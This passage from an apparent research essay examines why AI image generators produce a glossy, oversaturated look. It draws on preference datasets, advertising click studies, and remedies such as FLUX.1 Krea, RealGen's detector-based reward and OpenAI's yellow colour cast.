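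Few pairs that differ only in gloss would survive such a filter, since it keeps about one in 190 of them. The filter also magnifies other preferences, such as the one for well-formed hands, so gloss doesn't necessarily gain weight relative to them. A developer could offset the larger scores with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. But the reward model's 86% would be a very poor estimate of the share of people who like gloss. Ma and colleagues added Midjourney users' own selections without this annotation step, so the filter doesn't affect all of HPSv3's data.

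### Clicks, purchases and purposes

Advertisements can be used to study how people respond to images when they aren't acting as raters. Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, studied advertisements on Taboola, a platform that places them on news sites. In summer 2023 Taboola gave advertisers a tool that made images with Stable Diffusion 2. The researchers compared generated and human-made images that the same advertiser had launched on the same day in the same campaign, using 4,633 advertisements from 202 advertisers.

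Without this matching, people clicked on generated images 0.76% of the time and on human-made ones 0.65% of the time. Within matched groups, the difference disappeared. The researchers then had people judge whether each advertisement looked AI-generated. Generated images got significantly more clicks than human-made ones only when they didn't look generated.

The features behind that judgment only partly match the glossy look. People took strong colour as a sign of AI, but they associated large faces and high aesthetic scores with human-made advertisements. Exner and colleagues found that generated images had more of all three. So polish itself didn't put people off, but oversaturation may have. The looks weren't randomly assigned, so images that looked generated may also have had distorted hands or other faults that kept people from clicking. Stable Diffusion 2 produced many more of these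 faults than current models do.

Other commercial results are more favourable to generated images. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* describes an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. Marketers generated nature backgrounds and used an active-learning system to find the ones that performed well. These advertisements had an average click-through rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's. In *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025), fashion items designed with AI got 15.58% more clicks than other items in the same shops, and their conversion rate was 17.27% higher. The researchers think attractive generated models helped, but the clothes were also different and reached the shops faster.

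These studies show that generated pictures can sell things, and a purchase is a more serious decision than a click on one of two images. But the advertiser is the one using the picture, and wants the quick attention that a comparison measures, so raters' first impressions may be a good guide for that purpose. A shopper who buys a coat may not care about the picture once the coat arrives.

Even in advertising, an image's visual appeal only partly predicts whether people say they would click. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), 1,168 people looked at advertisements that teams had made with stock photographs or DALL·E 3 images, and rated whether the image was visually appealing and whether they were likely to click. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68, so differences in visual appeal accounted for less than half the variation in intended clicks. Teams that included an AI agent made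 advertisements with slightly less appealing images and better text than teams without one, and raters were about equally likely to say they would click on either group's advertisements.

Some users judge pictures by standards that general scorers don't measure. In *Measuring Preferred Representation*, which wasn't about gloss, leaders from three disability organisations in Kenya and the United States rated generated pictures of their communities. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wanted to see blind students in education and careers, and braille displays drawn correctly. The team had each leader rate one picture at a time, because it was hard to compare two pictures that failed in different ways. Scorers trained on these ratings matched the communities' judgments significantly better than widely used image metrics did.

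### Whether quick choices are still real preferences

Pairwise choices can be defended as real preferences, and perhaps as better evidence of what people want than complaints about the AI look, since people often say they want one thing and choose another. Gwern's account can support this defense, because it describes how a principled rater had to resist the pull of the glossy image. Liking attractive faces is a mistake only when the rater is judging fidelity or the prompt calls for something else.

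This reply makes a convincing case that raters like the pictures they pick, but it doesn't establish that they would make the same choice for a different purpose, after a longer look, or for every picture they see. Mannering and colleagues changed the strength of a preference just by changing the instructions, so a choice depends partly on what raters are asked. In Shen and colleagues' test of FLUX, trained annotators gave much higher aesthetic grades to the more realistic version, which suggests that the preference for gloss also varies with who is judging and how.

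Several results would count against the reply. People might choose the glossy picture for themselves but the plain one to advertise a flat. They might choose glossy pictures in single pairs but prefer the plainer generator when they see twelve pictures from each. Or they might pick a glossy picture to hang at home, then want to exchange it for the plain one a month later. If people still preferred gloss in all these tests, critics would have to accept that users want the look, and the gap between raters and users would explain little of it.

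Such tests need to be fairly large, because the preference for gloss may be slight. If the share of choices favoring the glossy image fell from 55% to 50%, researchers would need about 1,560 independent choices under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Companies with millions of users could collect that many in a day.

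## What developers changed to remove the look

Since mid-2025 several developers have tried to build generators without the glossy look. They made changes at different stages, so their successes offer evidence about where the look comes from. But some changed several things at once, and OpenAI's announcements describe better pictures but not how the company got them.

### New images and raters with one taste

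Black Forest Labs and Krea released FLUX.1 Krea on 31 July 2025. Black Forest Labs promised "no blown-out highlights, just natural detail" in a post quoted in The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*. The model has the same architecture as FLUX.1 [dev], so the difference in look comes from training.

Krea started from the untuned flux-dev-raw because it thought most open models had already been tuned too heavily to reshape. LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details* explains that Krea wants pretraining to cover as many kinds of picture as possible, including bad ones, provided the captions describe their faults. A user can steer a model away from oversaturation only if the model has learned what oversaturated pictures look like. Later training narrows the range on purpose. Krea calls this "the art of mode collapse", so it objects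 only to the direction in which other companies narrowed their models.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on images that Krea's team picked by hand to fit its taste. The team also added pictures from its earlier model, Krea 1, which helped keep the results stable. Meituan kept generated pictures out of pretraining, as did Lee and colleagues, because even a few spoiled the output. Krea's experience suggests that selected pictures from a generator without the look do less harm, at least late in training.

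The second stage was preference tuning with a variant of the TPO method, often in several rounds. The annotators knew the current model's strengths and weaknesses, and Krea showed them a varied set of pictures. They chose according to one artistic direction. Krea found that fewer than a million examples were enough for good results and that quality mattered more than quantity.

Krea had also tried tuning on public preference datasets. According to Weights & Biases, this often made compositions more symmetrical and bland and textures softer. The comparison is useful evidence because both attempts used preference tuning and differed mainly in whose choices the model learned from. But Krea observed this effect and reports no measurements, and the public datasets also contained different pictures.

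Black Forest Labs lists guidance distillation as a feature of the finished FLUX.1 Krea, so the model still has guidance built in. Turning guidance off therefore can't explain the improvement. But the team designed a training rule for fine-tuning that directly targeted guided pictures, and this could have corrected some of the excess colour that guidance adds.

### Whether people liked the plainer pictures

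Black Forest Labs reports that FLUX.1 Krea beat earlier open models in "human preference assessments" and was "on par" with closed ones such as FLUX1.1 [pro], the company's own commercial model. This suggests that images don't need gloss to please people, but the announcement doesn't give the number of raters, the prompts or the question they answered.

If FLUX1.1 [pro] had the gloss FLUX was known for, the tie suggests that a generator can please raters without it. Raters may still slightly prefer gloss. FLUX.1 Krea could have made up for a 55% preference for gloss with better composition or more interesting subjects. The test may also have been too small to detect such a preference. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error for an even split would be about 5 percentage points. A tie is also possible when some raters firmly prefer gloss and others firmly prefer images without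 it.

In a small comparison, Breunig, a writer on AI, had the language model Claude describe three photographs and gave the descriptions to FLUX.1 Krea and OpenAI's image generator. For a cat on a wooden cabinet, OpenAI's picture matched the description more closely, but Breunig much preferred Krea's. For a portrait of Breunig, OpenAI's generator produced shiny, smooth skin and a heavily blurred background, while Krea's picture had none of the AI look. Claude's description of the portrait included shallow depth of field and a "warm and inviting atmosphere", which partly explains the blur but not the shiny skin.

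Breunig first tried vague prompts, such as one for a portrait of a beautiful person. The models filled in different subjects and settings, which made their styles harder to compare. Detailed prompts solved this problem, but they are weaker evidence of what a generator does when the user leaves the style open.

### Rewards for looking like a photograph

Developers can also leave human preferences out of the reward. In *RealGen*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference score doesn't measure realism, since a completely realistic candid snapshot can score badly for lack of aesthetic appeal. They instead rewarded pictures that detectors of generated images classified as real photographs.

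The reward has three parts. The first comes from Forensic-Chat, a vision–language model that detects visible signs of generation, such as greasy skin, malformed hands and unnatural background blur. This part is the probability the model assigns to the answer "real" rather than "fake". The second comes from OmniAID, which detects traces that people can't see, such as odd noise patterns. It equals one minus the probability that the picture is fake. The third is a version of CLIP's score for how well the picture matches the prompt. Without it, the generator could get a high reward for a convincing photograph of the wrong thing.

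The three rewards have different scales, so Ye and colleagues standardise each one separately within each group of pictures before adding them together. Wang and colleagues criticise this method of standardising.

RealGen consists of FLUX.1 [dev] and a small language model that rewrites prompts. Both went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and the training data came mostly from real photographs. The team then trained the rewriter with the image model frozen, and afterwards the image model with the rewriter frozen. The rewriter learned to add detail, mention flaws, and append phrases such as "shot on iPhone". When training the image model, the team had to score finished pictures, because the rough, noisy ones that reinforcement learning often produces misled the detectors.

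To test the result, they collected 1,000 photographs, many of them portraits, and used their captions as prompts. For each caption, OpenAI's GPT-5 compared a generated picture with a real photograph and had to choose the more realistic one. A generator whose pictures GPT-5 couldn't tell from photographs would win 50% of the time. The table also gives each generator's HPSv3 preference score.

| Generator | Wins against real photographs | HPSv3 score |
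|---|---|---|
| RealGen with prompt rewriter | 50.2% | 11.1 |
| RealGen without rewriter | 43.4% | 13.6 |
| Nano Banana | 42.2% | 13.0 |
| SRPO | 40.7% | 12.4 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 37.6% | 12.5 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 36.4% | 12.0 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 33.7% | 12.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 23.8% | 12.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 18.3% | 8.2 |
| FLUX.1 Pro | 18.2% | 12.8 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 12.6% | 13.6 |
| SDXL | 9.2% | 9.9 |
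| Echo-4o | 6.3% | 12.3 |
| Bagel | 5.5% | 12.4 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 3.7% | 11.6 |

The photographs came from the internet and from free photography sites such as Pexels and Pixabay, where many pictures are polished. RealGen's 50% result therefore means that GPT-5 couldn't distinguish RealGen's pictures from photographs like these, but they might not pass for casual snapshots. GPT-5 may also judge realism differently than people do.

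Three of the most successful entries, RealGen, SRPO and FLUX.1 Krea, are closely related to FLUX.1 [dev], which won only 12.6% of its comparisons. The artificial look evidently isn't inherent to the FLUX architecture.

The scores also show that pictures can get a high preference score without looking artificial. Without its rewriter, RealGen matched FLUX.1 [dev] on HPSv3, and its pictures beat photographs more than three times as often as FLUX.1 [dev]'s did. However, RealGen trained mainly on photographs from the dataset behind HPSv3, which could have raised its HPSv3 score.

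Qwen-Image is evidence against the idea that optimizing for these scorers causes smooth skin. Ye and colleagues criticise its skin as overly smooth, yet of the 13 rival generators it had the lowest scores on HPSv3, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. If its developers had overoptimized any of the three, its score on that one should have been high. They could still have overoptimized a different reward.

Ye and colleagues also tuned FLUX.1 [dev] against PickScore and HPSv2.1 for comparison. Neither GPT-5 nor Effort, another detector, was part of the detector reward. Both scores run from 0 to 100, with higher values for pictures that look more real:

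| Reward used for tuning | Wins against real photographs | GPT-5 realism score | Effort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 12.6% | 43.0 | 14.9 |
| PickScore | 23.0% | 45.2 | 12.8 |
| HPSv2.1 | 19.1% | 39.0 | 11.5 |
| Detectors | 43.4% | 92.8 | 31.7 |

The detector reward worked far better than either preference score. But the preference scores also raised the win rate, which counts against the claim that they make pictures look less real. Ye and colleagues thought the resulting portraits still had oily textures and the style drifted towards cartoons, and Effort's scores fell slightly. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, human annotators gave FLUX lower grades for realism after most kinds of tuning against HPSv2.1. Tuning against a preference score may fix some faults and add others, in which case the verdict depends on which faults the judge detects.

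The size of the detector's advantage is also uncertain. RealGen's fine-tuning on real photographs probably contributed to it, and if the versions tuned on preference scores were not fine-tuned this way, the comparison overstates the effect of the detector reward.

A generator trained against a detector can learn to hide traces of generation without looking any better. RealGen's higher scores from GPT-5 and Effort suggest that it did more than fool the two detectors it trained against. But scores can vary widely between detectors. Forensic-Chat rated GPT-Image-1's pictures the most real among RealGen's rivals, while Effort rated them the least real of all. Ye and colleagues thought those pictures looked plastic and had a yellow-green cast, so a high score from one detector doesn't guarantee that a picture is free of gloss.

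Sangwu Lee had tried a similar idea while developing Krea's first model, using a small classifier trained to separate generated images from others as a reward. Lee said on the Hacker News forum that this hadn't worked well and that fine-tuning on good photographs had been more reliable. RealGen may have done better because it used larger detectors or because it began with fine-tuning of its own.

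Meituan also used a detector as a reward for LongCat-Image, alongside rewards for human preference, legible text and freedom from distortion. It applied these rewards in a final reinforcement learning stage that lasted only 300 steps. Most of the model's preference training came before that and used pairs of pictures for 4,000 steps.

Meituan made other changes that could improve texture. During fine-tuning, for example, it gave more weight to the late steps of noise removal, where fine detail appears. It also kept an ordinary aesthetic filter, discarding images that scored below 4.5 on LAION-Aesthetics. That cut-off would keep about half the images in LAION's own collection. A mild aesthetic filter evidently doesn't prevent a developer from making realistic pictures. But because Meituan combined several changes, we can't credit the detector alone.

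### Later models from Alibaba and OpenAI

Alibaba released Qwen-Image in August 2025 and an update, Qwen-Image-2512, in December. According to a copy of the model card in Hugging Face's *Qwen Image 2512 FP8*, the update greatly reduces the "AI-generated" look, especially for people, and renders landscapes and animal fur in finer detail. Alibaba Cloud illustrates the change with a couple in their seventies. It says the August model's images looked artificial because the model failed to draw wrinkles and other signs of age.

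That diagnosis covers both waxy skin and idealised faces, because removing wrinkles makes a face look smoother and younger. It describes the fault in the pictures but doesn't identify which part of the training caused it. Alibaba's better wrinkles could have come from more photographs of old people, a different reward or a larger share of training at high resolution.

OpenAI has described its progress in similar terms. *The new ChatGPT Images is here*, its December 2025 announcement of GPT Image 1.5, lists "how natural outputs look" among several smaller improvements but doesn't mention the yellow cast. The description of the OpenAI Podcast episode *Inside image generation's Renaissance moment* names photorealism as one of the advances in Images 2.0, the next version. For Images 2.5, OpenAI repeats its claim of more natural lighting and textures when it describes pictures made from a user's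 reference photos. Some of that improvement may therefore come from preserving the real light and skin in those photos, which wouldn't help someone who uses only a text prompt.

None of these announcements explains the yellow cast. TechRadar mentions two theories, that the generator was imitating old paintings or that its training data contained many paintings and warm-toned images. *Fixing OpenAI’s color bias with simple RGB scaling* describes a more useful test, in which Freepik, a company that sells stock images and AI tools, gave the GPT-4o image generator high-quality pictures and asked for exact copies. The copies kept much the same content, but they all came out warmer, with the same yellow cast.

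In the test, the generator was given the right colours, so the colour cast is unlikely to have come mainly from prompts that suggested warm scenes. But training data, preference tuning and a fault in the part of the system that produces the final pixels could all shift colours in this way. Meral and colleagues found that a single fixed adjustment can reproduce most of the effect of preference tuning, which shows that tuning could add the same shift to every picture.

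Freepik corrected the yellow cast after generation by scaling the red, green and blue values. If a wall that should be neutral grey (200, 200, 200) comes out as (210, 200, 170), multiplying red by 0.95 and blue by 1.18 restores it. Applying the same multipliers to the whole picture removes an even tint. This correction can't add pores that the generator never drew, so a yellow cast and waxy skin are different kinds of fault and may well have different causes.

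### What a successful remedy reveals about the cause

FLUX.1 Krea, LongCat-Image and RealGen each combined several changes, while the other remedies changed only one stage:

| Remedy | Main change | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Krea | Annotators | Hand-picked images; an untuned starting model |
| Krea 2's fine-tuning | Data | None at that stage |
| LongCat-Image | Data | Detector reward; more weight on late steps |
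| RealGen | Reward | Fine-tuning on real photographs; rewritten prompts |
| SRPO, compared with Direct-Align | Reward | None |
| Sadat and colleagues' correction to guidance | Sampling | None |
| Freepik's colour correction | Processing after generation | None |

Even a remedy that changes only one thing doesn't identify the source of the look, because a change at one stage can undo the effect of another. Freepik removed the colour cast through colour correction, without changing the generator, but this doesn't show that a lack of colour correction caused the cast.

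The same problem affects preference tuning, which can remove gloss equally well whether earlier preference tuning or training data caused it. Suppose preference tuning raises the share of glossy pictures from 20% to 65% in one model. A second model has had no preference tuning, but 65% of its pictures are glossy because its training data were glossy. A developer then tunes both on the choices of raters who prefer plain pictures by 55 to 45, with λ at 0.1. This divides the odds of gloss by about 7.4, and the glossy share falls to 20% in both models.

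Leaving out the suspected cause would test it better than adding something to counteract it. RealGen and SRPO added training to a finished FLUX.1 [dev], so their success doesn't show what caused the gloss. FLUX.1 Krea comes closer, because Krea started from flux-dev-raw, the model before Black Forest Labs' tuning, and did its own tuning instead. But Krea also selected realistic images, which could have removed some gloss already in flux-dev-raw.

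The remedies are good evidence that preference tuning doesn't inherently produce gloss. FLUX.1 Krea used preference tuning with different raters, and SRPO kept the HPSv2.1 scorer but changed how it turned the scores into a reward. The choice of tuning target seems to matter more than the use of preference tuning.

This conclusion is compatible with overoptimization, since replacing the reward would fix the problem if the old reward model overestimated how much people like gloss. But replacing it would also work if the old model was accurate and its raters really did like gloss. Krea replaced the raters too, so its success can't show whether earlier reward models overestimated how much their raters liked gloss.

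### New house styles

A model tuned to look plainer still has a default look. Krea deliberately tuned its model towards one team's taste, and Ye and colleagues object that the method depends on the annotators' subjective preferences. If Krea's annotators leaned only slightly towards grain and soft daylight, strong tuning could amplify that preference until nearly every picture was grainy and softly lit.

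RealGen's reward doesn't use annotators, but the system could still develop a style of its own. Its rewriter adds "shot on iPhone" to prompts because the phrase helps pictures pass for real, but a phone snapshot doesn't suit someone who wanted a studio portrait. Lee and colleagues later rewarded variety in Krea 2's rewriter, which reflects the same risk.

Breunig expects such styles to multiply. As tuning gets cheaper, animation studios and production houses may build models for their own use, and the makers of public models may compete on taste. Generated pictures could then stop sharing the glossy look while each generator's style remained easy to recognise.

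FLUX.1 Krea seems easier to move away from its default look. In Guo and colleagues' test, requests for unattractive pictures changed its output more than they changed FLUX.1 [dev]'s. Black Forest Labs also describes FLUX.1 Krea's images as diverse. But according to Weights & Biases, Krea plans to move from a single aesthetic direction to many personalised ones, which implies that the released model has a single one. Researchers could test how distinctive that aesthetic is by asking viewers to sort unlabelled pictures by generator. If viewers picked out FLUX.1 Krea's pictures as easily as FLUX.1 [dev]'s, Krea would have replaced one recognisable style with another.
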